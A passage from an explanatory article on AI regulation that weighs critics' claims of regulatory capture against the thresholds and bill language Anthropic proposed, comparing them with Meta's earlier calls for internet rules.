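His reason is that one reckless company could put everyone at risk, no matter how careful the others are. Anthropic has also taken some steps alone. It waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on its successors, and it has delayed training its next model from November to January.

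Sacks calls the plan regulatory capture, meaning that an industry gets rules that suit its largest members. He argues that a big company can spread the fixed cost of audits over one family of models, but a small firm that customises many models cannot. He also told Amodei and Altman in September that nobody was stopping them from slowing down. Karpf (2026), who comes from the other side politically, is also suspicious in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noting that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public.

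Meta's record makes these suspicions reasonable. Khan recalls that Meta began setting up its own oversight schemes around 2018, and that juries later learned what it had concealed about harm to children. Mark Zuckerberg called for internet rules in 2019, but the laws Meta campaigned for put much of the work on other companies.

The same check gives a mixed result for Amodei. The framework Anthropic published in June would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Those thresholds would exempt the small firms Sacks worries about. In his November essay, as quoted by thezvi, Amodei also argues that complying with the law should not protect a company from lawsuits and that states should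 be free to go further in most areas. He thus rejects the two favours that critics of Section 230 would most expect an industry to request.

But the bill that Anthropic circulated in October was weaker than the essay. It would have let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, called the proposal "a bad joke". The Next Web reported that the bill would also have overridden some state laws, and that Anthropic admitted some of the wording was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it. Casar thinks even the November version is inadequate. He wrote that blog posts are nice but laws are better, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

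The comparison with the platforms' calls for regulation partly holds. Its main weakness is that Amodei is asking to give a veto over his products to a government that has already blocked two of them and labelled his company a security risk. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally wait for a friendlier government.

Industry leaders also disagree about what they want. Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Musk spoke to Trump this year about their objections to an industry-funded regulator and stalled the plan. All three later signed the voluntary accord.
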